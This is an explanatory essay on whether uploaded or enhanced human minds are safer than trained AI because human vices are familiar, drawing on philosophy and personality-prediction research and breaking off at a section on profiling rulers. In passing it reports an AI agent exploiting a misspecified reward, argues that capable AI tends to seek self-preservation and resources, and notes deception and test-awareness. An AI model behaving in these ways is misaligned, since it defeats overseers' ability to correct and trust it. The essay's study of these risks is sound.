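# Are human-derived minds safer because human vices are familiar?

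## Why would familiar human vices be safer than unfamiliar machine failures?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI discuss two broad ways of making a mind more capable than any living person. Engineers can train an AI, as they do with current chatbots, by running an optimisation process over data and rewards until the system performs well. Its behaviour comes from that process, not from human biology. The other way is to make a *human-derived mind* by copying or improving a human mind, using a computer model of a brain, genetic selection or editing, drugs, or implants. *Enhancement* is any intervention that raises a person's cognitive ability well above what it would have been.

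Some researchers would rather see human-derived minds come first, partly because people know how people go wrong. Greed, vengeance, paranoia and ambition appear throughout recorded history, and most adults have met them in some form. A trained AI may do harm in ways that nobody thought to guard against. On this view, even a dangerous human mind would be less risky, because others could see the danger coming.

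In this debate, a *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a mind comes to do serious harm. A mind is *legible* when its observers understand it well enough to predict its likely failure modes. The claim is that human-derived minds are safer because human minds are legible and trained AI is not.

### Routes to a human-derived mind

Whole brain emulation would copy a person most literally. In one often described version, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons in each layer and their connections, and load the data into a program that simulates how neurons behave. If the model, called an *upload*, is detailed enough, it behaves as that person would. The philosophical paper *Everything and More* describes the goal as a software model of one's mind that could move to new hardware. This matters for safety because software runs faster on faster computers, and whoever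 holds the file can make a thousand copies.

The biological routes to greater intelligence start with humans. In genetic selection, prospective parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one whose DNA predicts higher ability. Genetic editing changes the DNA directly. A drug alters the chemistry of an existing brain, and an implant would connect that brain to a computer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called methods that strengthen human intellect "intelligence amplification", and counted even a scientist with a good workstation as an early case. He expected this approach to be much easier than AI because the hardest development work has already been done in humans.

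Neuromorphic AI is related to brain emulation and easily confused with it, but its designers borrow general principles of the brain without copying any particular person's brain. Conclusions about human-derived minds apply to such a system only if the borrowed principles include whatever produces human behaviour.

By 2026 no human-derived route had come close to producing a mind far above the human range. Brain emulation was the furthest off. Neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but that brain has about 140,000 neurons, against some 86 billion in a person's, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of how each cell behaves. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) judged that solving everything by detailed biophysical simulation was "likely to be many years out". Companies were already offering to score IVF embryos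 for predicted intelligence, but choosing among a handful of siblings should add a few IQ points at most. Gene editing is difficult because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Stimulant drugs give healthy adults small and uneven gains. Implants have let paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech, but restoring a lost ability is some way from adding a new one.

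### Four familiar vices

The argument works only if each vice follows a pattern, so that someone who spots the vice can say what is likely to happen next.

| Vice | What the person wants | What tends to set it off | What an observer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | Money, land or goods beyond any need | An unguarded prize, or a neighbour who has more | Theft and bad faith whenever the gain outweighs the likely cost; some care not to damage the prize; openness to a bribe |
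| Vengeance | The suffering of a particular person or group | An injury, an insult, a humiliation | A target that others can name beforehand; harm that brings the avenger no profit; little concern for the avenger's own losses |
| Paranoia | Safety from enemies, many of them imaginary | Secrecy, a rival's success, a real plot that failed | Attacks that come first and fall on close associates; suspicion of any concession |
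| Ambition | Rank, power or fame | A vacant post, a weak rival, a recent success | Alliances that last as long as they are useful; a wish to keep followers, since a ruler needs someone to rule |

People use their knowledge of human vices constantly, mostly without noticing. An auditor who learns that a company's treasurer has gambling debts and sole access to the accounts knows which ledgers to open, even though the two have never met. A minister whose king has just executed two colleagues on thin evidence has good reason to be afraid, even if he is loyal.

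Paranoia differs from the other three because the desire to be safe is ordinary and the fault lies in what the person believes. An observer who recognises paranoia must therefore still find out whom the person suspects. Greed is easier to anticipate, because most people can tell what is worth stealing.

### The argument in five premises

Nobody has to accept the conclusion as a single intuition. It breaks into steps:

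1. Humans do serious harm in a small number of ways, and people know what those ways are.
2. Someone who knows how a mind tends to fail can predict its failures.
3. Someone who can predict a failure can take steps to prevent it.
4. All of this stays true of a human mind after copying or enhancement.
5. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how trained AI fails.

It would follow that a human-derived mind is safer than a trained AI of similar ability. This conclusion is harder to refute than it looks because it is comparative. Listing the crimes of gifted people doesn't refute it, since its defenders already grant that a human-derived mind could be terrible. They claim only that we would have some warning.

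The claim that humans fail in only a few ways is incomplete even for ordinary people, because the four vices describe individuals and much of the worst human conduct is collective. In a 2025 discussion under the online essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, its author attributes genocide and slavery to several causes acting together. Some instigators are psychopathic. Many others are self-interested and talk themselves into convenient beliefs about the victims. Some participants don't believe the excuses but fear for their families if they stop going along. None of these motives is mysterious, but someone watching only for greedy or vengeful people would have missed most of the participants.

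Predicting harm lets someone prevent it only if they can act. An auditor who foresees fraud can lock the accounts, but a minister who foresees his own arrest in detail may still have nowhere to run. People learned the patterns of human vice almost entirely from humans under *constraint*, meaning that something outside them could stop, punish or remove them. A much more capable mind might escape that constraint.

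The argument also needs the claim about enhancement to extend what we know about people to a mind no one has met. The evidence for the first three premises all comes from unmodified brains at ordinary human speed and ability. A defender must explain why a change large enough to be worth making would leave the motives recognisable.

Human-derived minds and trained AI also differ less in predictability than defenders of human-derived minds suppose. Defenders can cite cases such as a boat-racing program that drove in circles, crashing into obstacles, because its designers had specified the reward slightly wrong. Knowledge of human behavior would not have predicted this. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out the argument that agents with very different final goals will often share certain intermediate ones: improving themselves, preserving themselves and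 their goals, and acquiring resources. If that is right, people can expect a capable AI to seek resources even if they know nothing else about it. They know far more about jealousy or debt, but this is a difference in how much they can predict, not in whether they can predict anything.

### What an observer can foresee, and whether it is good

How much the argument can show depends on which of two kinds of prediction it supports. *Predicting the kind* means knowing which sorts of failure to expect across many minds. *Predicting the case* means knowing whether, when and how one particular mind will fail. The Scottish philosopher David Hume unintentionally illustrated the difference in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He imagined a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon, and who has no better reason to expect to find it there an hour later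 than to expect it to float off like a feather. Hume could be sure that someone in the crowd would steal the purse without knowing who.

Knowledge of human vices helps predict what a crowd will do, as when Hume expected a purse of gold left at Charing Cross to be gone within an hour. A project that creates one human-derived mind has to predict an individual. Knowing the common vices helps its overseers decide what to watch for, but doesn't settle whether this person will turn on them. An adult who volunteers for emulation has decades of conduct that others can examine, whereas an embryo chosen for its genes has no record, so its makers can rely only on what they know of humans in general. Even the adult's record is a limited guide. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, and that a copy may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details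 wrong or receives different inputs. How well knowledge of a person's character predicts their conduct is an empirical question.

Being easy to understand is also different from being good. A jailer who beats a prisoner every evening at six is predictable but cruel. People who argue for human-derived minds often claim both that humans are understandable and that they are, on the whole, decent. These claims need different evidence. History might support the first while undermining the second, and the evidence that a tyrant was easy to understand is usually a record of the people he harmed.

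Mineault and colleagues note that humans wage war, favour their own family, party and race, and fall for manipulation, and that intelligence has never guaranteed ethical conduct. They propose copying only selected features of the brain into AI, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This would be an odd proposal from someone who thought familiar vices were safer. A system with only part of a human mind might be nicer than a person but also harder to understand, since everything people know about each other comes from dealing with complete human minds.

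### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument comes from Hume, who held that human nature keeps the same principles across nations and ages, so that "the same motives always produce the same actions". He listed ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit among these motives, and thought that a reader who wanted to know the Greeks and Romans should study the French and English. If a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, Hume argued, listeners would know at once that he was lying. Three of the four vices in the modern argument already appear in Hume. However, he allowed for differences of character and opinion, and he was trying to show that human action is as regular as the rest of nature, not writing about safety. He also inferred this uniformity from people who shared one nature. Enhancing a mind would alter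 that nature, so anyone who uses Hume's conclusion to defend human-derived minds has to show that it still holds after the change.

In 2010 an advocate of emulation applied the idea to uploads, asking readers online to compare two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe to be friendly, examine it as a psychiatrist might, and connect it to the internet. In the other, the world uploads a thousand of its best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. The advocate thought failures in the second world would be more survivable, because if a few uploads proved to be sociopaths, the others could stop them. The advocate also saw a political advantage, because an average person can easily grasp the danger of uploading a sociopath and would notice weak safeguards, but cannot judge whether an AI is friendly.

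This second point is the better one. Experts are few and have their own interests, and a society has some hope of regulating a danger that a jury or a parliament can understand. The thousand uploads, on the other hand, would be safe mainly because there are enough of them to check one another, which works only while no single upload gets far ahead. Being easy to understand has little to do with it. The advocate also conceded that a sociopath in power might take an interest in torture, which an indifferent machine would not. Critics at the time replied that power corrupts people, and that for millions of years natural selection had favoured those who were good at getting and using it. Others thought that a faulty brain model might itself produce a sociopathic copy. Supporters answered that an emulation accurate enough to work at all would probably also have motives close to the original's,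 whereas the designers of an AI can finish a working product without making it safe.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulating human brains. People might understand an emulation's performance better than an AI's, emulations might inherit human motives, and the transition to superhuman minds might be slower. Only the first concerns legibility, while the others concern goodness and time to react. Bostrom had reservations about all three, and Everitt and colleagues count him among the critics of brain-based routes. One worry they summarise is that an emulated person may behave less morally than the original because the emulation's surroundings and abilities would be so different. Bostrom also expected the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI, and a crude technique to arrive before a faithful one, so a programme meant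 to build a legible mind could first produce a distorted, only roughly human mind that is hard to understand.

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) made a more confident version of the argument in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Writers on AI safety usually warn against imagining an AI as a kind of person, but Jilk and colleagues argued that doing so is appropriate and even crucial for a system modelled on the essential computations of human cognition. Designers could use what people know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training. They also suggested that the drives behind social interaction may be necessary for intelligence to develop, which would give designers a natural place to cultivate friendliness. According to Everitt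 and colleagues, Jilk's group answered the objection that a brain-like system might lack the safeguards of an exact copy by saying that proving properties of any AGI will probably be hard. That is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that knowledge of human drives would be enough.

In the 2025 essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, one of the paper's four co-authors still endorses much of the 2017 logic but drops its "rather optimistic conclusions", describing them as a compromise between the co-authors. The co-author argues that a human-like AI would probably lack people's social instincts, which are difficult to reverse-engineer. Even with those instincts, humans are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, and an AI would not live in it. The essay also lists unpredictability and deceptiveness among the traits that humans share with truly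 dangerous AI. The co-author wants the public to think of AI as human-like because the comparison ought to frighten them.

The most recent influential statement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose halting frontier AI and using the time to enhance human researchers, who might then work out how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. They write that augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They see an enormous gulf in thought and motivation between people and AI, and a similarly large "comprehensibility gap", even when training has made the AI sound like a person.

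Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions that narrow the claim considerably. They have modest enhancement in mind, a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and say that nobody would have to keep a mind intact while it grew into a vast superintelligence. The researchers should be visibly altruistic from the start, grow smarter slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares call fear of a power grab entirely reasonable. They also describe humans as "pre-aligned", which is a claim about goodness and would need defending even if everyone agreed that people are easy to read. They are left with a case for a small team whose safety would come mostly from careful selection and supervision.

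Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on otherness and control in the age of AGI, applies Yudkowsky's earlier arguments about AI to humans. He agrees that we have a rich history and hard-won rules of thumb for dealing with humans. But he argues that if the worry about AI is that a mind with slightly wrong values would ruin a future it controlled completely, then no human looks safe with that much control either. He thinks many humans would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals, but he objects to assuming that shared brains and genes settle the question.

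### Fang and talon

In 1993, Vinge reported that he had hoped to find a clearly safer route to superhuman intelligence in amplified humans, but had not. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to see competition as deadly. He suspected that much of this deadliness had become unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. A creature built from nothing would not carry that inheritance, and Vinge thought it might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

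Vinge and the defenders of human-derived minds agree about human motives, but he predicts a bad outcome from them. He hedged the comparison with machines heavily, though, and the possibility of a benign machine does not make one likely. Everitt and colleagues set out Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so kindness will not appear by itself as a system grows more capable. A mind without inherited aggression may also lack inherited sympathy, and it could still compete with people for resources it needed. Vinge's case is stronger on cruelty, because a human-derived mind could start out vengeful or able to enjoy another's pain, while a machine would have to acquire these traits.

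In the 2025 blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt, a researcher who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), answers his worry about an elite. The post concedes that if only a few people have access to enhancement, a minority with bad aims might capture the technology, or those who have it might drift away from everyone else's morals, but argues that wide access would strengthen the majority that keeps such people in check. This remedy suits embryo selection fairly well, since many families could use it and the children would take twenty years to grow up. It suits emulation badly, because the first group to run a working upload could have a million copies of one person at work before anyone else could run a second mind to counter them.

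## How accurately do people predict one another from character?

Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how well someone's character predicts what they will do, and were disappointed by the early results.

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported tests in which thousands of American schoolchildren had a chance to cheat, steal or lie when they seemed to be unobserved. Children who cheated in one test were only slightly more likely than others to cheat or steal in the next. The correlation between any two tests averaged about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 means it predicts it exactly. A year later Theodore Newcomb looked for introverts and extraverts among boys at a summer camp. Staff kept daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at table or how long he played alone, and the average correlation from one situation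 to another was about 0.14.

Suppose honest behaviour in two situations correlates at 0.2, and Anna behaves more honestly than Ben in one of them. If honesty follows a bell curve, the chance that she also behaves more honestly in the other is about 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Walter Mischel gathered decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, recounts that Mischel proposed the term "personality coefficient" for a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, which turned up whenever researchers compared a trait score from a questionnaire with conduct measured in some other way. Psychologists took this as a ceiling on what traits could predict, and Richard Nisbett later raised it to 0.40. The book started the person–situation debate, over whether conduct comes mainly from the person or from the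 circumstances. Funder, who took the side of traits, considers the debate long finished and thinks nobody who follows the research could still call traits an illusion. He is probably right about that, but the low correlations were real, and later researchers mostly changed how they interpreted them.

### One act and the average of many

Seymour Epstein answered Mischel in 1979 with a paper subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time". His students kept daily records of what they felt and did. A student's record for one day poorly predicted the record for another. But according to *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019), students' average behaviour over 14 days correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with their average over another 14 days.

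The arithmetic behind this is older than the dispute. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how much more reliable a test becomes when examiners make it longer. It applies to behaviour if each situation counts as one question on the test:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between behaviour in any two situations, k is the number of situations in each of two sets, and R is the correlation between average behaviour in the two sets. If r is 0.2 and k is 25, the numerator is 25 × 0.2 = 5 and the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so R is about 0.86.

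A correlation of 0.2 between situations means that about 20% of the variation in how people behave on any one occasion comes from lasting differences between them. The other 80% comes from things specific to the occasion, such as mood, company and luck. Averaging over 25 occasions leaves the lasting part at 20 and cuts the rest to a twenty-fifth, from 80 to 3.2. The lasting part is then 20 out of 23.2, which is 0.86 again.

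An observer who knows someone's average can also try to predict one new act, and the same assumptions give a figure for that.

| Past situations averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new situations | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column never exceeds about 0.45, the square root of 0.2, however long the record, because the other 80% of the variance is specific to the new occasion. So Mischel and Epstein were both right. A trait predicts how someone will tend to behave over a month quite well, but what they will do on a particular day rather badly.

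The formula also treats the situations as interchangeable. Epstein himself warned that averaging over the wrong things loses information and can make a measure less reliable. A bank that wants to know whether a clerk will embezzle learns little from a score that mixes his behaviour at the till with his behaviour at parties.

Small correlations can matter a great deal when they apply repeatedly. Funder and Ozer cite the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of about 0.06 with the result of one turn at bat. This surprised Abelson, because teams pay millions more for a good batter. But a player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many attempts the small advantage decides games. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to a friendly student who arrives at college. If friendliness has a correlation of only 0.05 with how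 well one conversation goes, and she has twenty conversations a day, the effect on her popularity should be visible in under a month.

Traits predict major life outcomes for much the same reason. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 published links between traits and such outcomes in preregistered studies, typically with about 1,500 people each. He replicated 87% of them, though the effects were typically 77% of their original size. In the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*, Soto speaks of grounds for "cautious optimism". Caution is warranted because his participants came from online panels and described their own lives at a single point in time, so he could show that traits are linked to the lives people report,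 which is weaker evidence than forecasting those lives. Individual effects are also often small. Funder and Ozer cite a review by Brent Roberts and colleagues in which no trait's correlation with how long people live exceeded 0.24 and most were under 0.10, although intelligence and social class did no better.

Character also tends to become steadier with age. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 studies that followed people over time. Over about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at thirty, and it levelled off around 0.74 between fifty and seventy. On this measure, a sixty-year-old would be a better choice to emulate than a twenty-year-old.

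### People differ from themselves

People's behaviour varies widely around their own average. William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined studies in which people reported their behaviour several times a day. Trait scores predicted people's typical level of behaviour. But, according to *How Stable, Really?* (2022), each person's behaviour varied more from one report to the next than typical levels varied between people, and the ordinary participant "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". In a more recent study of the same kind, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), lasting differences between people accounted for between 48% of the variation (for extraversion) and 58% (for agreeableness). That is much more than the 20% in the worked example, probably because people were rating themselves, and self-ratings are more consistent with one another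 than acts are.

Mischel's later answer, with Yuichi Shoda, was to describe each person by how they behave under particular conditions. One child becomes aggressive if an adult warns him but not if another child teases him, and a second child does the reverse. On average they look equally aggressive, but a teacher who knows them both could predict which one will become aggressive in a given situation. This kind of prediction is familiar to anyone who has lived with a difficult relative, and it may be the best there is. But the patterns it relies on are less stable than average behaviour. Funder reports a study by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which people's average levels of behaviour had a stability of around 0.80, and their individual patterns across situations only about 0.30.

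Funder sees another drawback to making descriptions more specific. Describing Mary as dominant at work but not at home is more accurate than calling her dominant, and describing her as dominant in budget meetings is more accurate still. But each step covers fewer situations, until the description amounts to predicting that Mary will act in budget meetings as she always has. To predict her behavior in a situation she has never faced, an observer has to fall back on the broad trait, the kind Mischel criticized. The argument for human-derived minds relies on these broad descriptions, because "greedy" and "ambitious" are supposed to carry over to circumstances no human has been in.

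### What observers expected in Milgram's laboratory

Traits leave much of people's behavior unexplained, but the situation does not necessarily explain the rest. In 1983, Funder and Ozer reanalyzed famous experiments that had seemed to show how powerful situations are, including studies of whether bystanders help a stranger and Stanley Milgram's work on obedience. They calculated how strongly the circumstances that each experimenter varied correlated with what people did. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.42, about the same as the supposed ceiling for traits. Some readers concluded that situations don't matter either, but Funder and Ozer thought these were large effects and that psychologists had underrated traits.

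Milgram collected predictions before he ran his obedience experiment, which makes it one of the best tests of whether people can predict how others will do wrong. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man was told to give another volunteer an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and moving up one switch at a time to 450, two steps beyond a label reading "Danger: Severe Shock". The other volunteer was an accountant playing a part, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon after he fell silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him up to four times, in set phrases, to go on.

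Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students in their last year at Yale and asked how 100 Americans would behave. On average they guessed that 1.2 of the hundred would go to 450 volts, and the highest guess was three. In fact, 26 of the 40 participants went all the way, and none stopped before 300 volts. Psychiatrists were even further off about a version in which the victim cried out and demanded to be let go. They expected most people to stop at 150 volts, 4% to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to finish, according to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, but 25 of 40 finished.

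This failure is worse than misjudging an individual, because the students and psychiatrists only had to predict how people in general would behave, which Hume's purse of gold suggests should be easier. Destructive obedience was also already familiar. Milgram opens his paper with the Nazi death camps and quotes the novelist C. P. Snow's remark that people have committed more hideous crimes out of obedience than out of rebellion. His forecasters were educated people living less than twenty years after the war, and they knew that ordinary men had followed murderous orders, but they did not expect men from Connecticut to do the same.

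Obedience also varied with details that few people would have thought important. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, in which 43.6% of 740 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, one in 40 went that far. When they only read out the questions and somebody else worked the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When two other "teachers" refused to continue, 4 of 40 went to the end, and when the person in the chair was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 did. The paper also mentions archival work that found troubling differences between what Milgram published and what his staff did, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the gap between them and a forecast of one in a thousand is too wide to be explained by those differences.

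Someone who believes that humans are legible can fairly reply that introductory psychology courses have taught obedience since 1963, and the lesson still seems to be true. When Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were ready to continue past that point, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. This similarity after 45 years is much what Hume would have predicted. But psychologists learned this by running the experiment, after intuition and professional training had both suggested otherwise. What people know about human failure comes partly from results that surprised them, and nobody can say how many more surprises there are.

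### How sure people are

People tend to overestimate how consistent others' social conduct is, which may make their weak predictions more harmful. In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life* (1986), Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett asked people questions like the one about Anna and Ben, such as how likely a pupil who beats another in one spelling test is to beat her in the next, or how likely the friendlier of two people on one occasion is to be friendlier on the next. People's estimates for abilities were fairly close to the measured figures, but they greatly overestimated how consistent social conduct is from one occasion to another. They also understood that twenty spelling tests are a much better guide than one, but did not apply the same idea to friendliness or honesty. Kunda and Nisbett's explanation was that people have had better practice at judging abilities because they can count and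 score them, which they don't do with honesty.

In five studies reported in *The Overconfidence Effect in Social Prediction* (1990), David Dunning and colleagues asked participants to predict which of two things a particular person would do in various situations, and to say how likely they were to be right. Participants were consistently overconfident, most of all when they felt surest. They did especially badly when they predicted that someone would act differently from most people. For example, a participant who decided that his roommate was the sort of person who would refuse something most people agree to was usually both confident and wrong.

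Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had proposed a mechanism that fits this. People judge how well a description matches a type and largely ignore how common the type is. In their best known test, some participants read personality sketches said to come from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read the same sketches with the numbers reversed. Both groups gave almost the same odds that each man was an engineer. This habit is dangerous when predicting rare acts, because it makes a cold, ambitious man look like a future tyrant, though very few such men become tyrants, and makes a warm man look safe.

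A mind planning serious harm has a strong reason to lie about it, and people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. People told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear. Police officers and other presumed experts did no better than students. Most of the lies were told in laboratories with little at stake, so a liar with more to lose might be easier to catch, though Bond and DePaulo found only modest support for this. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie outside the laboratory, most said they had learned of it from a third party or physical evidence, often long afterwards.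 Hardly any had relied on the liar's manner alone. These findings are therefore much less worrying for overseers who can check a human-derived mind's statements against records than for those who can't.

Defenders of ordinary human judgement think this literature gives an unfair picture. Funder complained in 1987 that psychologists had flooded the field with studies of error, and that other researchers were disproportionately likely to cite them. A mistake in an artificial task doesn't prove that people misjudge their friends. Decent evidence for his side comes from a 2008 study in which Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear small recorders for four days, then compared the recordings with ratings from the wearers and from their friends and family. Friends and family were about as accurate as the wearers at predicting how much the wearers would talk, laugh or argue. Funder also doubts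 that people always underrate situations. If they did, he says, parents and governments would constantly be amazed at how easily a small change of circumstances alters other people's behaviour, but more often they are amazed at how little it does.

His defence is strongest for people who know each other well and for everyday conduct. Neither condition is likely to hold for a mind with powers that no acquaintance has seen it use.

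### More data and better machines

Human observers may have too little information, or make poor use of it. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), using data from the Fragile Families study. The study had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child and collected almost 13,000 variables about each. Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job. They withheld some of the outcomes at fifteen to score the predictions.

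The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, a correlation of roughly 0.45, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. Complex machine learning models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked in advance. Whatever method they used, the teams tended to make large errors on the same families. This suggests that the data lacked relevant information, or that the outcomes depended on events that nothing recorded at age nine could have revealed.

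Language models have since produced results that appear much better. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had written for that experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments outside its training set.

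Centaur usually predicts a person's next choice in a task from the choices that person has just made in it. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play through whole experiments without a person's earlier choices to go on, its behaviour drifted systematically away from what people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and in some tests the model still predicted the original human answers well, although a person would have followed the new instructions. They explain this by saying that the model had learned patterns in the answers and made little use of information about the task. Without a human mechanism, there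 is less reason to trust the model in situations unlike those in its training data, though Binz's team could fairly answer that good prediction is still useful.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model could predict individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person. On a long social survey, its answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so Park's group rated the simulations 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. In economic games, where participants divide money with strangers or decide whether to trust them, the comparable score was 0.66, on a scale where 1 means doing as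 well as the person's own second attempt.

In a 2025 project at Columbia University, Tianyi Peng and colleagues simulated members of a national panel using their earlier answers to a large set of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulated twins. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* reports that the correlation between a person and their twin averaged only about 0.2 across 164 outcomes. The detailed personal data helped somewhat in ranking people against one another, but it did not make particular people's exact answers much easier to predict. The twins were also less varied than the humans.

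Machines predict averages far better than they predict individuals. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions of the average effects in 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The pattern in Epstein's diaries therefore also appears when the observer is a machine. Park's simulations ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may predict individuals better. How much better depends on how much of the 80% in the worked example comes from hidden information, which a better observer might find, and how much comes from chance.

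### Acts without precedent

The act that matters most for a powerful mind is something like a seizure of control, which it would never have done before and would need to do only once. Researchers have long tried to predict other rare and serious acts. In *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 365 studies from half a century and found that known risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, with no improvement over that period. Violence is easier to predict, mostly because researchers study it in people who have already been violent. In a 2012 review covering nearly 25,000 people, Seena Fazel and colleagues found that 41% of those whom a risk test had marked as dangerous went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk.

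The 41% depends a lot on how common offending was in that group. Equally good prediction of something rarer gives a much worse result. Suppose that one person in a thousand would do some terrible thing if they had the chance, and that a trait score has a correlation of 0.30 with the inclination to do it. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, about eight in a thousand of the highest-scoring 1% of people would do it. That is eight times the ordinary rate, which would be useful to an insurer, but more than 99% of the group would never do it, and over nine-tenths of the people who would do it score too low to be in the group. Funder and Ozer's more encouraging illustration, in which a correlation of 0.30 gives 65 right predictions out of 100, assumes that half of all people do the thing being predicted.

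Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is close to right for a person with vastly greater ability and a real opportunity. It could be one in three. There are records of how often suicide and assault happen, but none for this, except perhaps the conduct of people who have held absolute power, whose contemporaries did make forecasts about them. Asking the candidate wouldn't settle it. Milgram described his experiment to 110 people, including psychiatrists and students, and asked how they themselves would behave. All of them said they would stop before the end.

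Defenders can still say that knowing the common vices helps overseers decide what to guard against first, and they can expect an emulated person's ordinary conduct to settle into a pattern. An upload running a hundred times faster than a person would produce years of decisions in weeks, and the formula suggests that its average behaviour in familiar work would soon be very predictable. But its overseers might then feel that they know it well, as Dunning's participants did, even though the record would still contain no example of the decision they most wanted to predict.

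Engineers could test an emulated person in a way that psychologists have never been able to test anyone. They could save a copy of the person, stage a temptation and record the response, then restore the copy and repeat the test a thousand times with small changes. They would then be predicting an average instead of a single unprecedented act, and averages are more predictable. The results would be informative only if the person believed the temptation was real, and anyone clever enough to be worth emulating would presumably suspect a test.

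## How well have rulers been forecast from what was known of them?

Governments have more reason than psychologists to predict what one particular person will do. A wrong forecast about a foreign ruler can lead to war, so intelligence services have put a great deal of money and talent into the problem. They also have decades of the ruler's speeches and decisions to study. If familiarity with human motives lets anyone predict individuals as well as people in general, it should let these services predict rulers.

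### Profiling a leader from a distance

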